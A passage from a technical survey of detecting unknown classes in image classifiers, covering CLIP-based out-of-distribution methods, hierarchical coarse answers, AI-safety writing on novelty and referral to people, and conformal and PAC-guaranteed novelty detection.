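MCM uses only the listed names, although the text encoder can process any word. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) had already improved CLIP's detection by adding the names of the unknown classes, which makes them unseen classes in the terms used here. Esmaeilpour, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Zero-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection Based on the Pre-trained Model CLIP*, instead let a second model guess names from each picture. Their method, ZOC, has three steps:

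1. A caption generator, trained on ordinary captioned photographs, reads CLIP's image features and writes a description. At each word position, ZOC keeps the 35 likeliest words.
2. CLIP compares the picture with the listed names and all of these words, using one softmax.
3. ZOC adds up the probability of the listed names:

   familiarity(x) = sum of p(y|x) over the listed names y

   It rejects the picture if the sum is too low.

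The method can reject a picture even when the generator does not guess the right name. In one example, the list has airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer and dog, and the picture shows a boat. The generator does not produce "boat", but it produces other words that fit the picture better than the six listed names, so the method rejects the picture.

ZOC averaged an AUROC of 91.0% on five collections of small pictures, compared with 87.3% for CLIP's ordinary softmax. Its errors show a weakness that later methods share. When "espresso" was on the list, the generator produced "coffee", which took so much of the probability that ZOC rejected a picture of an espresso. It also accepted a picture of guacamole because the picture matched "frying pan", which was on the list.

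ZOC fails on long lists. With all 1,000 ImageNet classes, its false-positive rate was 85.2%, about twice MCM's. *Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) attributes this to the generator, which often fails to produce useful names when the list is long. Ming and colleagues note that the generator can also produce words that overlap with the listed classes.

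### Learning to match "no"

*CLIPN for Zero-Shot OOD Detection* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) shows that ordinary CLIP cannot reject images like the zebra by comparing them with texts like "a photo without a wildebeest". CLIP's similarities between dog pictures and texts about dogs, cats, no dogs and no cats largely overlap.

CLIPN adds a second text encoder for negative texts. This encoder starts as a copy of the original. Training on about three million captioned pictures then adjusts both the encoder and learned vectors that replace words such as "without". For each picture, training treats the negated version of its own caption as false and the negated captions of other pictures as true. A further loss pushes each text and its negation apart. The image encoder and the original text encoder do not change.

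For each class j, the two texts compete for the picture:

no_j = exp(s_j^no/τ) / [exp(s_j/τ) + exp(s_j^no/τ)]

Wang and colleagues offer two decision rules. The first finds the class with the highest ordinary probability and rejects the picture if its no_j is above one half. The second uses every class to compute a probability for "unknown":

p_unknown = 1 − sum over j of (1 − no_j) × p_j

The second rule rejects the picture if p_unknown is larger than every p_j, so it overrides a confident answer only when the evidence against that answer is strong. Suppose the ordinary probabilities for wildebeest, buffalo and hyena are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.05, and the "no" probabilities are 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The first rule rejects the picture because 0.7 exceeds one half. Under the second, p_unknown is 1 − 0.279, or about 0.72, which is less than 0.84, so the answer remains wildebeest.

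In the ImageNet test, thresholding the second rule's score gave a false-positive rate of 31.1%, and thresholding the first rule's score gave 38.6%. Wang and colleagues compare these with the 42.7% published for MCM, but CLIPN builds on a CLIP model trained on a different, larger collection, so some of the gain may come from the training data. They also say it is uncertain whether CLIPN works on specialised pictures such as medical scans and satellite images.

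### Mined negative labels

NegLabel, introduced by Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, goes back to the dictionary that failed Miller and colleagues, but chooses different words from it. It measures how close each WordNet noun and adjective is to the listed names and keeps the 10,000 that are farthest away. The measure ignores the closest 5% of listed names, so that one odd name on the list cannot rule out a useful word. The score has the same form as ZOC's:

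S(x) = L / (L + N)

L is the sum of exp(s/τ) over the listed names, and N is the same sum over the negative labels.

Suppose the zebra's similarities to wildebeest, buffalo and hyena are 0.27, 0.25 and 0.24, and its similarity to each of two negative labels, "barcode" and "crosswalk", is 0.28. At a temperature of 0.01, S is about 0.18, which is low enough to reject the zebra even though neither negative label describes it. For a photograph with a similarity of 0.29 to wildebeest and 0.20 to each negative label, S is above 0.99.

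With thousands of labels, small similarities add up. If all 10,000 had a similarity of 0.20 to the wildebeest photograph, together they would outweigh the right name, and S would drop to about 0.45. NegLabel therefore splits the labels into 100 groups, computes a score for each group and averages the scores. In this example, every group gives 0.99. In the ImageNet test, the grouping lowered the false-positive rate from 28.2% to 25.4%.

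Jiang and colleagues use a simple model to explain why many negative labels help. In it, a picture from a seen class matches each negative label with probability p_1, and a picture from an unknown class does so with a higher probability p_2. With M independent labels, the expected numbers of matches differ by M × (p_2 − p_1), while the random spread grows only with the square root of M. More labels therefore separate the two groups better, as long as the added labels are as good as the first.

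The false-positive rate fell from 36.1% with 1,000 labels to 25.4% with 10,000, then rose to 31.7% with 50,000. The rate rose as the method ran out of distant words and added ones closer to the listed names. Choosing 10,000 words at random gave 34.7%. This helps explain why Miller and colleagues' longer lists did harm, since they had deliberately added nouns related to the listed classes.

Distance between words is an imperfect guide to how well the words match pictures. *NegRefine* (2025) points out that a negative label can name a subcategory of a listed class. CLIP tends to give specific names higher similarities than general ones, so the subcategory scores higher than the listed class and NegLabel rejects a picture it should accept.

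### InterNeg

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts*, trace such errors to NegLabel's choosing its negative labels by comparing texts with texts, whereas CLIP is trained to compare pictures with texts. In one of their examples, a picture of a triceratops matched the negative label "Amauropelta", a group of ferns, better than "triceratops". In another, no single negative label matched the picture better than the correct name, but many weak matches together outweighed it.

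Their method, InterNeg, chooses labels by comparing them with pictures. It averages the features of 16 labelled pictures of each listed class to get a typical picture m_i. A candidate word t is acceptable only if, for every class i,

cos(t, m_i) < cos(name of class i, m_i)

so the word fits the typical picture of each class less well than the class's own name does. InterNeg ranks the acceptable words by their total shortfall across all classes and keeps the top 2,000.

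The second part runs while the system is in use. When a picture's score falls below a fixed level, InterNeg treats it as unknown and searches for a few artificial words whose text features match the picture. If these words pass the same test, they become new negative labels, and InterNeg keeps the best 2,000. After rejecting some zebras, the system has something close to a name for them without a person supplying it.

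Most of the improvement comes from the artificial words. Better word selection alone lowered the false-positive rate from 25.4% to 24.1%, and adding the artificial words lowered it to 14.0%. That result depends on processing unknown pictures and recognising some of them without help, so the first picture of a zebra does not benefit from later ones.

Xu and colleagues call InterNeg zero-shot because it does not train on the labelled pictures. It still needs them, so the listed classes count as seen in this report. Four pictures per class were enough for InterNeg to beat its closest competitor. *TINS* (2026) has since adopted the same way of choosing labels.

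### Current figures and their cost on listed classes

The table gives the false-positive rates that Xu and colleagues report for a mid-sized CLIP model at 95% retention, with the 1,000 ImageNet classes on the list. The distant unknowns come from the four usual collections, and the similar ones come from two collections built to be hard.

| Method | What it adds to the listed names | Distant unknowns | Similar unknowns |
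|---|---|---|---|
| ZOC | Words generated from each picture | 85.2% | – |
| MCM | Nothing | 43.9% | 79.0% |
| CLIPN | A trained encoder for "no" texts | 31.1% | – |
| NegLabel | 10,000 distant dictionary words | 25.4% | 69.5% |
| InterNeg | Better-chosen words and rejected pictures | 14.0% | 65.4% |

MCM's 79.0% may be too high. The same table gives MCM an average of 68.5% on three distant collections. In the other test, MCM's rates on two of these are 32.2% and 58.5%, so the third would have to be about 115% to give that average, which is impossible. Xu and colleagues probably took the two sets of MCM results from different set-ups.

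InterNeg improves on MCM for distant unknowns, wrongly accepting about one in seven compared with more than two in five. When the unknown classes resemble the listed ones, it still accepts nearly two in three. Web-scale training gives no clear advantage on these similar unknowns. InterNeg and ASH, which trims the features of a classifier trained on the ImageNet classes, both have an AUROC of 82.2% on them in the same comparison. The two are also close on distant unknowns, at 96.7% for InterNeg and 96.1% for ASH.

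Every false-positive rate in the table is measured at a setting that rejects 5% of the pictures from listed classes. Jiang and colleagues write that NegLabel has no impact on classification performance, which is true of the names it gives, but the rejected pictures get no name. The CLIP model in these tests is about 67% accurate on ImageNet, so accuracy after rejection must be between 62% and 67%, depending on how many of the rejected pictures it would have named correctly.

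The methods probably differ in this respect. Like the softmax thresholds described earlier, MCM tends to reject pictures that the model would have got wrong. NegLabel and InterNeg add up the scores for all the listed names, so a husky that looks equally like a malamute is easily accepted. Jiang and colleagues present this as an advantage, and it is one for detecting unknown classes, but it also means that these methods reject fewer ordinary mistakes, so more of the 5% may be right answers.

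In the worst case, every picture of a listed class that InterNeg rejects would otherwise have been classified correctly. Even then, InterNeg reduces the total number of mistakes once about 5% of pictures show unlisted classes that are very different from the listed ones, or about 13% if the unlisted classes are similar to them. A camera trap is closer to the second case, since most animals that an ecologist forgot to list will look like some that are on the list.

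A shorter list helps. When Jiang and colleagues tested NegLabel on unknown classes similar to the listed ones, its false-positive rate was about 5% with 10 or 20 classes on the list and 40% with 100. The ecologist should therefore leave out animals that do not live in the area.

*Partition, Refine, and Detect* (Zhang, Teng and colleagues, 2026) reports that a recent object detector shows the bias towards familiar classes described earlier, even when the user names the new classes.

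### Conversational models

A conversational model does not need a list, because a user can ask it what the picture shows. *On Large Multimodal Models as Open-World Image Classifiers* (Conti et al., 2025) tests 13 such models on ten image datasets. Scoring the answers is difficult because an answer can be true but too general, such as "dog" for a beagle. The paper therefore uses several measures, including whether the right name appears in the answer and how close the answer is to that name in meaning. Many errors were answers that were too general or confused similar classes, and more specific prompts and step-by-step reasoning reduced them.

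Free naming works without listing the zebra in advance, but it does not provide a way to reject unfamiliar animals. A model that does not recognise an animal can still give it the wrong name, and without a list the user has no fixed set of labels to check the answer against.

Many users supply options anyway. Miyai and colleagues (2024), in *Unsolvable Problem Detection*, made multiple-choice questions about pictures impossible to answer. In one version they removed the right option, much as Miller and colleagues removed the right class name. In the others, they replaced all the options with irrelevant ones or paired the question with an unrelated picture. They tested the models with no hint, with an added option such as "none of the above", and with an instruction to say when no option fits. GPT-4V and LLaVA-NeXT, leading models of the time, both had trouble with these questions. Much stronger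 models have since replaced them, so those scores are weak evidence about current systems.

The scoring rule is still useful because a model gets credit only if it answers the original question correctly and declines the altered version. A model that declines everything, as some did in the earlier insect test, would score zero.

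## Giving a coarser answer instead of a wrong one

A classifier may fail to identify the species of a small bird in a photograph but still assign near-certain confidence to "bird", and rejecting the photograph discards that information. Dymond places the coarser answer, "bird", midway between reporting uncertainty and naming the new class.

### Climbing a tree of classes

The method needs a tree that groups the classes. In a small one, sparrow and finch belong to "bird", bat belongs to "mammal", and both groups belong to "animal". The classes at the ends of the branches are the leaves. An ordinary classifier gives each leaf a probability, and a group gets the total of its leaves:

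p(group) = sum of p(leaf) over all leaves under the group

The user sets a confidence target. The classifier starts at the most likely leaf and moves up the tree until it reaches a node whose confidence meets the target.

Suppose a classifier assigns a photograph probabilities of 0.45 for sparrow, 0.40 for finch and 0.15 for bat, and the target is 0.80. Sparrow falls short, so the classifier moves up to bird, which has 0.45 + 0.40 = 0.85, and answers "bird". With a target of 0.90 it would move up again and answer "animal", which is unlikely to be wrong but gives almost no information.

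The 0.85 is calculated on the assumption that the animal is a sparrow, a finch or a bat. If it is a pigeon, the sum is trustworthy only if the network spreads its probability among the pigeon's relatives, which ordinary training doesn't require. A new species of bat, photographed at dusk, might get the same three probabilities. The classifier would then wrongly answer "bird" with a confidence of 0.85, although its best leaf had only 0.45, so adding the probabilities would make the mistake look more certain.

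### Trading specificity for accuracy

Deng, Krause and colleagues (2012), in *Hedging Your Bets*, count an answer as correct if it is the true class or any group containing it. By that standard, a classifier that always answers "animal" is perfect, so they also reward specific answers:

reward of a node = log₂(all leaves) − log₂(leaves under the node)

Their method, DARTS, picks the node with the largest value of (reward + λ) × probability and raises λ until accuracy on a validation set reaches the target. In the example, the rewards are 1.58 for sparrow, 0.58 for bird and 0 for animal. The answer is "sparrow" when λ is 0, "bird" once λ passes 0.54 and "animal" once it passes about 3.3. The target applies to the average over all pictures, so a single answer may have a probability below it.

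Deng and colleagues tested this on 1,000 ImageNet classes, using a classifier that predated the wide use of deep networks and named 41.5% of the pictures correctly. With a 90% accuracy target, DARTS gave an exact class (a leaf) for 28% of the pictures, an intermediate group for 55%, and the uninformative top node for 17%. Correct exact answers on these seen classes therefore fell by at least 13 points, to at most 28%, but false answers also fell, from 58.5% to about 10%.

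Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2024), in *Hierarchical Selective Classification*, compare giving a coarser answer with rejecting the input. In their hypothetical example, a model analysing a brain scan assigns a probability of about 0.33 to each of three malignant tumour types. A classifier that can only name a specific type or reject the scan gives no answer, while one that uses a tree of classes reports "malignant" with 99% confidence.

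The worked example uses their climbing rule. An alternative rule picks the most specific node anywhere in the tree that meets the target, but raising the target can then turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Suppose a classifier shown a bat assigns 0.40 to bat, 0.35 to sparrow and 0.25 to finch. With a target of 0.38, both rules answer "bat". With a target of 0.55, the alternative answers "bird", which has 0.60 and is wrong, while the climbing rule moves up to "animal". Under the climbing rule, raising the target never makes a correct answer wrong.

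Goren and colleagues measure how much information the answers keep:

coverage = 1 − log(leaves under the answer) / log(all leaves)

A leaf has a coverage of 1 and the top node has a coverage of 0. For one modern network on ImageNet, lowering the average coverage from 1 to 0.8 cut the error rate from 13% to 4%. With 1,000 classes, a coverage of 0.8 is roughly equivalent to narrowing each picture down to four classes. Across 1,115 networks, the area under the curve of error against coverage was about 15% smaller on average with climbing the hierarchy than with outright rejection.

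They also set the threshold from labelled examples. For each example, they find the lowest threshold that would have made the answer true, then sort these values and choose one that is high enough for the desired share of examples. With a target of 99% accuracy, average coverage was 0.40, compared with 0.22 for DARTS. The guarantee requires future pictures to come from the same mix as the labelled examples, so it no longer holds when new species appear.

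These tests used only seen classes. Even on those, CLIP did much worse when it classified from class names alone than when it had a final layer trained on labelled ImageNet pictures, which improved the same area by 45% on average.

### Placing a new class under its nearest known group

With summed probabilities, "bird" can mean either that the classifier cannot distinguish between sparrow and finch, or that the animal is neither. *Hierarchical Novelty Detection for Visual Object Recognition* (Lee, Lee et al., 2018) separates the two cases. Its system outputs either a known leaf class or "new bird", meaning a class absent from training whose closest known group is bird.

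Their top-down method puts a small classifier at each group. A picture starts at the top and follows the most likely branch at each step until the probabilities are close to even. To encourage stopping, training uses pictures from outside each group as stand-ins for new classes, much as the entropic open-set loss does. A wrong turn near the top rules out every correct answer below it, so errors build up in deep trees.

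The flattened method avoids this by choosing once from a single list of every leaf plus a "new" class for each group. Training hides some known classes and treats them as new, as DeCoOp later did. For example, pictures of Persian cats serve as examples of "new cat" when only Persian cats are hidden, and of "new animal" when all cats are hidden.

Lee and colleagues got the best results by feeding the top-down outputs into the flattened method. The table gives the share of new-class pictures that each method placed under exactly the right group, with the scores adjusted so that accuracy on known classes was 50%.

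| | DARTS, adapted | Combined method |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 10.9% | 18.8% |
| Animals | 36.8% | 53.6% |
| Birds | 40.4% | 43.3% |

The ImageNet test is very hard, with about 16,000 new classes and 396 groups. The scoring is also strict. The combined method answered "cat" for a serval, which is true but counts as an error because the closest group is "wildcat".

A known accuracy of 50% is low compared with that of the attribute-based method SynC, which, on the same animals, correctly named about 91% of the pictures from seen classes before any adjustment. The gap makes the harm look larger than it is, because Lee and colleagues also count "new cat" as an error for a known Siamese cat, though a user would still learn that it was a cat. Deng and colleagues would count "cat" as correct for the same picture, so accuracies from the two papers are not comparable.

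The tree can also help with zero-shot naming. When Lee and colleagues added tree-based descriptions to the usual attributes, the area under the seen-unseen accuracy curve rose from 0.51 to 0.57 on animals and from 0.24 to 0.30 on birds.

*Semi-Supervised Hierarchical Open-Set Classification* (2026) criticises many of these methods for needing a manually set bias to balance known against new classes. *ProHOC* (Wallin, Kahl and Hammarstrand, 2025) avoids this bias by training a separate network for each level of the tree. A network that separates cats from dogs can rely on ears and tails, while one that separates breeds needs details such as fur patterns. For an unfamiliar breed of cat, the breed network's prediction should therefore have low confidence and the cat-or-dog network's prediction high confidence.

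ProHOC then picks the node with the smallest expected distance from the truth, counted in steps along the tree. If "bat" is attached directly to "animal" in the earlier example, "sparrow" is on average 1.25 steps from the truth, "bird" 1.15 and "animal" 1.85. ProHOC therefore also picks "bird", but without using a confidence target.

### Coarse labels for unknown objects

An object detector has to find a new object before it can label it. *Beyond Flat Unknown Labels in Open-World Object Detection* (Zhang, Lu and Betz, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car, which should wait for an unknown animal but steer around unknown debris. The paper's detector, BOUND, labels unfamiliar objects with a group from the class tree.

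On one standard split of 80 everyday classes, BOUND assigned the correct parent group to 15% to 30% of the unknown objects it detected. On another split, the figure was only 4% or 5%, because that split keeps similar classes together, and a detector that has seen no food in training cannot learn what "food" looks like. On a larger collection with about 1,200 classes, BOUND assigned the correct group to 79.5% of the unknown objects it detected with a shallow tree and 38.1% with a deeper one. It detected about 27% of the unknown objects, so even with the shallow tree, only about a fifth of all unknown objects received a correct coarse label.

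In *NEST*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) improve both steps. They found that their basic detector located most unknown objects but dropped them from its final list of 100 per image because patches of background scored higher. NEST instead ranks each box by how well it seems to fit an object of any kind.

NEST represents each group as a region in feature space and uses these regions to choose a group. It builds the "animal" region from known animals such as dogs and giraffes, then widens it to include unseen animals such as zebras. It learns how much to widen the region by hiding known classes during training, much as Lee and colleagues do. The table gives results as the detector learns more of the 80 classes in random order.

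| Known classes | Unknown objects found | Right group, among those found | "Object" is the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54% |
| 40 | 33.1% | 36.9% | 17% |
| 60 | 40.9% | 49.5% | 0% |

The 65% is less impressive than it looks because, with only 20 known classes, many groups have too few members to learn from, so the correct label for about half of the unknown objects is just "object". The last row is a better test, since every unknown object there belongs to a more specific group. NEST scores 49.5%, against 38.2% for an adapted DARTS, which often chose the wrong group. Summed probabilities therefore often fail to meet the earlier condition that a new object's probability should go to its true relatives.

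A version of the detector that could not answer "unknown" labelled 66% of trucks "car", although the coarser label "vehicle" would have been correct.

The full NEST detector was slightly less accurate on known classes than a detector with only those classes. On one benchmark, its mean average precision, a standard score for finding and naming objects, was 62.4%, compared with 63.3% for the other detector.

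### The cost of a needlessly vague answer

Guha Roy, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, assigned a penalty to vague answers. They trained a classifier on 26 common skin conditions, which make up about 80% of cases in their data. Another 199 conditions make up the rest, some with a single case. Their label tree has two groups, common and rare, and they tested the classifier on rare conditions that were absent from training.

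The classifier has an output for each common condition and for each of 68 rare ones used in training. It sums the rare outputs to get the probability that a case lies outside the 26. The training loss has two parts:

loss = loss on the exact condition + λ × loss on common versus rare

| λ | Accuracy on common conditions | AUROC for unseen rare ones |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.6% | 78.3% |
| 0.1 | 74.0% | 79.4% |
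| 0.5 | 62.6% | 75.1% |
| 1 | 50.5% | 71.3% |

A small weight on the coarse distinction improves detection slightly but lowers performance on common conditions by 1.6 points. A large weight worsens both, so emphasising the broad category in training does not necessarily teach the network to recognise it in new cases.

Guha Roy and colleagues then assign penalties, which a dermatologist checked. A wrong diagnosis carries a penalty of 1, whether the condition is common or rare. Withholding a diagnosis carries a penalty of 0.5 for a common condition and none for a rare one. The system should therefore abstain when the chance that its best answer is wrong exceeds half the chance that the condition is common. If a case has an 80% chance of being common, the system should abstain when its best diagnosis has a probability below 60%.

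The final system had the lowest cost when it caught 92% of the rare cases. But 44% of the test cases were rare, compared with about 20% in the full data, so the system should probably abstain less often in a clinic with the usual mix of cases.

The same penalties apply to the bird example, assuming the animal is one of the three listed. Answering "sparrow" has an expected penalty of 0.55, and rejecting the photograph has a penalty of 0.50. The expected penalty for "bird" is 0.15, for the chance that the animal is a bat, plus 0.85 times the penalty for a true but vague answer. "Bird" is therefore the best choice if the penalty for vagueness is below about 0.41. An ecologist counting all birds might set that penalty near zero, while one looking for a rare finch might set it close to the penalty for rejection.

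### Where the tree misleads

A tree helps only if it groups classes by visual features the network can detect, and many trees group them by meaning instead. Wallin and colleagues found that one widely used ImageNet tree puts laptops under portable computers and computer keyboards nine steps away under electronic equipment. A network that gives the two classes similar scores would have to move far up the tree to reach a group containing both. Wallin and colleagues rearranged parts of the tree by appearance, which works better for the network but may give groups that are less useful to people.

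A similar problem arises with living things. Zhang, Lu and Betz point out that a penguin looks much less like a typical bird than a sparrow does, so BOUND learns how strongly each class should depend on its parent. This helps when penguins are a known class, but not when a new species resembles a distant branch of the hierarchy, as the bat at dusk does.

A coarser answer can also be correct but useless for the decision at hand. A tree of species groups venomous snakes with harmless ones, so the answer "snake" doesn't tell a hiker whether the animal is venomous. In the dermatology study, "not one of the 26" covers both conditions that cause temporary discomfort and conditions that can kill.

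A user can add up probabilities over any set of classes, even without a tree of species. The set could be all venomous animals, or the bicycles, scooters and mopeds that Wallin and colleagues group as slow-moving vehicles. For a new species, though, the sum is reliable only as far as appearance predicts danger, and a harmless snake may look almost exactly like a venomous one.

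## What the safety literature asks of a classifier that meets novelty

Writers on AI safety are more interested in what follows a classifier's mistakes than in its accuracy. Labelling a venomous snake "harmless" and labelling a zebra "wildebeest" count the same towards accuracy, although only the first mistake is likely to get someone killed. These writers ask whether anyone finds out that the classifier has become unreliable, and whether the rest of the system can respond in time.

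### Detecting poor performance

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, gives the example of a cleaning robot trained on factory floors. In an office, it may encounter a pet for the first time and try to wash it with soap. According to the paper, a model whose inputs change should still perform well much of the time. It should also detect when it is performing badly, so that it can act cautiously or ask a person.

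Misplaced confidence prevents a classifier from referring cases to a person. For example, a medical system may make a wrong diagnosis with such high confidence that it never refers the case to a doctor. Safety checks can fail in the same way. If a robot relies on a trained vision system to confirm that a route is clear, the system may report a blocked route as clear in unfamiliar surroundings, without any warning.

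The usual statistical correction weights each training example by its probability at the new site divided by its probability in training. If infrared photographs are five times as common at the new site, each infrared training photograph counts five times. This can't help with zebras, because the training set has no zebra examples to reweight. The correction also assumes covariate shift, in which the relation between input and label stays the same. *Concrete Problems* argues that nobody can test this assumption without labels from the new site, so the correction may fail without anyone noticing.

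The paper also describes unsupervised risk estimation, which uses unlabelled inputs to estimate how often a model is wrong. This may work even where accurate predictions are hopeless, because the method then only has to report a high error rate. An ecologist might learn that the classifier now mislabels 30% of the photographs from one camera, but the estimate would not identify or correct the individual errors.

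### Ambiguity in what the classifier learned

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) surveys eight research areas for keeping advanced systems in line with their operators' intentions. One is inductive ambiguity identification, which means finding inputs for which the training data don't determine the right answer. *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute talk on the same agenda, singles out this problem for technical discussion.

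Suppose every wildebeest in the training data stands on grass and every buffalo stands in water. A rule based on the animal and a rule based on the background fit these pictures equally well. The two rules give different labels to a buffalo on grass, so that is the picture to show a person. Because buffalo are a seen class, a novelty detector might not flag this picture.

The talk covers a formal version called KWIK, for "knows what it knows". In the simplest case, a learner starts with 1,000 candidate rules, one of which is correct. It answers when all the remaining rules give the same label, and otherwise requests the label from a person. Each label it receives eliminates at least one rule, so the learner makes at most 999 requests and never gives a wrong answer. This works only if the correct rule is among the candidates. If none of the rules can output "zebra", they may all label a zebra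 "wildebeest", and the learner will give that wrong answer without requesting a label.

Alex Turner's 2018 post *Open-Category Classification* deals with that case. Turner wants a classifier to answer "I don't know" for inputs well outside its training set, and proposes training it to minimise a total of three things:

- its errors on the training examples
- the complexity of its rule
- the share of all possible inputs to which it gives a class name

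The last term resembles open space risk, an older measure of how much of the space far from the training data a classifier assigns to known classes. The complexity term stops the classifier from memorising the training pictures and rejecting everything else. Turner accepts that such a classifier may get a few training examples wrong to avoid assigning too much space to known classes, so the method can reduce accuracy on seen classes even before anyone sets a threshold.

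Measuring the share of all possible images is impractical, so Turner suggests measuring it in a compressed space that another network has learned. In his earlier version, *Ambiguity Detection*, he worried that this assumes the compressed space represents new things as well as old ones. He accepts the assumption in the later post, but the worry seems justified, since zebras and wildebeest may overlap in the compressed space too. Neither post reports an experiment.

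### Failing safely

Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, define safety in terms of harm, which they limit to unwanted outcomes whose severity passes some threshold. Making a system safer means reducing the risk of harm, where the probabilities are known, and the epistemic uncertainty about it, where they are not. By this definition, failing to recognise a pedestrian is a safety problem, but misnaming a zebra in a wildlife survey probably isn't.

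Safety measures in engineering can be sorted into four groups: designing the hazard out, leaving a safety margin, failing safely, and procedures such as audits and training. Rejecting an input is a way of failing safely, as are the electrical fuse and the dead man's switch on a train. A person then typically examines the rejected input.

Varshney and Alemzadeh warn that low confidence, the usual trigger for rejecting an input, is unreliable where it matters most, in regions with no training data. Classifiers tend to be least confident near the boundary between two classes. That makes sense when plenty of training data shows where the classes overlap, but without data the boundary's position depends on the type of model, and distance from it means very little. For rare combinations of features, they recommend sending the input to a person regardless of the classifier's confidence. This is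 practical for a skin photograph, but a system that must act within milliseconds needs a reasonable way to stop operating instead.

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) treats novelty as something for an organisation to monitor. Its examples are nuclear power plants, aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where operators have to hear about unusual events early. An anomaly detector should catch most hazards and raise few false alarms, since people who receive too many will stop paying attention. It should also help explain where an anomaly came from and whether it is dangerous or a nuisance. When the detector finds something serious, it can switch the system to a fail-safe policy and alert a person.

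Hendrycks and colleagues consider an opponent, which the camera trap example lacks. People who misuse an AI system have a reason to try methods nobody has seen before, and may use AI to avoid detection. A threshold tested on randomly chosen new classes offers little assurance against someone searching for inputs that pass it.

These proposals would each treat a zebra differently. A system built on Taylor and colleagues' approach requests help only if its candidate rules disagree about the zebra. A system built on Turner's should reject the zebra if it lies outside the small region the classifier accepts. Varshney and Alemzadeh would first ask how much harm a mistake would do, and Hendrycks and colleagues would also count the alarms that an operator has to read.

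More recent work mostly connects these ideas to existing methods. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) matches particular causes of shift with safety problems. It argues that some methods for handling a shift directly serve a safety goal, and that when the two fields define a problem the same way, methods from either can be used in the other.

### Conformal prediction and new classes

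A safety engineer would like a guarantee that holds for new classes as well as old ones. Conformal prediction, which outputs a set of labels instead of a single one, seems a natural candidate because its guarantee holds whatever classifier it uses.

For each label, the method computes a nonconformity score, which measures how surprising that label would be for the input. It keeps every label whose score is at or below the threshold for that class. With a 95% target, the wildebeest threshold is set so that 95% of held-out wildebeest photographs score at or below it. The resulting set for a new photograph may be {wildebeest}, {wildebeest, buffalo} or empty. If the photograph shows a seen class and comes from the same source as the training data, the set contains the right label with a probability of about 95%.

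For a zebra, the set should be empty. Fern, Dietterich and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Behavior in Open Worlds*, tested whether it is. They trained one kind of classifier on handwritten digits with some digits held out. They also trained AlexNet on cats, dogs, fictional animals and string beans, then showed it mushrooms. Their measure was

ambiguity = (labels in the set − 1) / (training classes − 1)

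This score is 0 for a single label and negative only for an empty set. With AlexNet's four classes, a perfect detector of mushrooms would score −1/3. The average for the held-out digits was below zero, but they called it "far from perfect" and concluded that standard conformal prediction does not reliably detect new classes.

The conformal guarantee limits how often the prediction set for a known class, such as wildebeest, omits the right label. It doesn't cover zebras, because their label isn't on the classifier's list. With a 95% target, a zebra gets an empty set only if, for every class on the list, it looks more unusual than about 95% of that class's real members. Lowering the target to 80% would give more zebras empty sets, but it would also omit the right label for about one wildebeest in five.

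Fern and colleagues proposed running an anomaly detector before ordinary conformal prediction. The detector would use its own threshold to decide between "known" and "unknown", and only known inputs would go on to conformal prediction. The system would raise an alarm unless the detector returned only "known" and conformal prediction returned exactly one label. The proposal left open how to set the detector's threshold without examples of new classes.

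### A guarantee for detecting new classes

Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018), in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, found a way to set it. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning that the guarantee holds with high probability and up to a small error. Their example is a survey of freshwater insects, in which the samples always include some species the classifier never learned.

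The method needs a detector that gives each input a novelty score, a clean set of examples from seen classes, an unlabelled field sample that mixes familiar and novel insects, and an upper limit on the share of novel insects in that sample. The novel insects don't need to be labelled, because their scores can be worked out by subtraction.

Write F(t) for the share of a group that scores at or below a threshold t, and α for the novel share of the field sample. The field sample is a mixture, so

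F_mixed(t) = (1 − α) × F_familiar(t) + α × F_novel(t)

Rearranging gives the share of novel inputs that the threshold would miss:

F_novel(t) = [F_mixed(t) − (1 − α) × F_familiar(t)] / α

Suppose 10% of the field sample is novel. At some threshold, 90% of the clean examples and 81.5% of the field sample score below it. The formula gives (0.815 − 0.9 × 0.9) / 0.1 = 0.05, so the threshold misses 5% of the novel insects. In a sample of 1,000, the system raises an alarm for 95 of the 100 novel insects and 90 of the 900 familiar ones. The algorithm chooses the highest threshold that keeps the estimated miss rate within the user's limit, because a higher threshold gives fewer false alarms.

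FPR95 fixes the share of familiar inputs that the classifier keeps and lets the miss rate vary. Liu and colleagues fix the miss rate instead, which suits a safety requirement but puts no limit on false alarms for familiar classes. A detector that scored inputs at random would still meet a target of catching 95% of novel insects by flagging 95% of the familiar ones too.

Dividing by α makes the estimated miss rate sensitive to small errors in the field sample, and more so when novel insects are rarer. If the measured share of the field sample below the threshold were 82% instead of 81.5%, the estimated miss rate would double to 10%, and at 81% it would be zero.

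To control such errors, Liu and colleagues prove how many examples are enough. If the clean set and the field sample each contain n examples, the guarantee holds with a probability of at least 1 − δ when

n > ½ × ln[2 / (1 − √(1 − δ))] × (1/ε)² × [(2 − α)/α]²

where ε is the extra miss rate that the user accepts because the samples are finite. If δ and ε are both 0.05 and the threshold aims for a 5% miss rate, the theorem promises that the system will catch at least 90% of novel inputs. With a novel share of 50%, this takes about 7,900 examples in each set. With 10% it takes about 315,000, and with 1% about 35 million.

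Far fewer are enough in practice. Liu and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with a target of catching 98% of novel inputs. The table gives the average share it caught.

| Novel share of the field sample | 100 examples | 1,000 examples | 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 71.0% | 88.4% | 93.2% |
| 10% | 90.7% | 96.0% | 97.5% |
| 50% | 97.0% | 97.9% | 97.9% |

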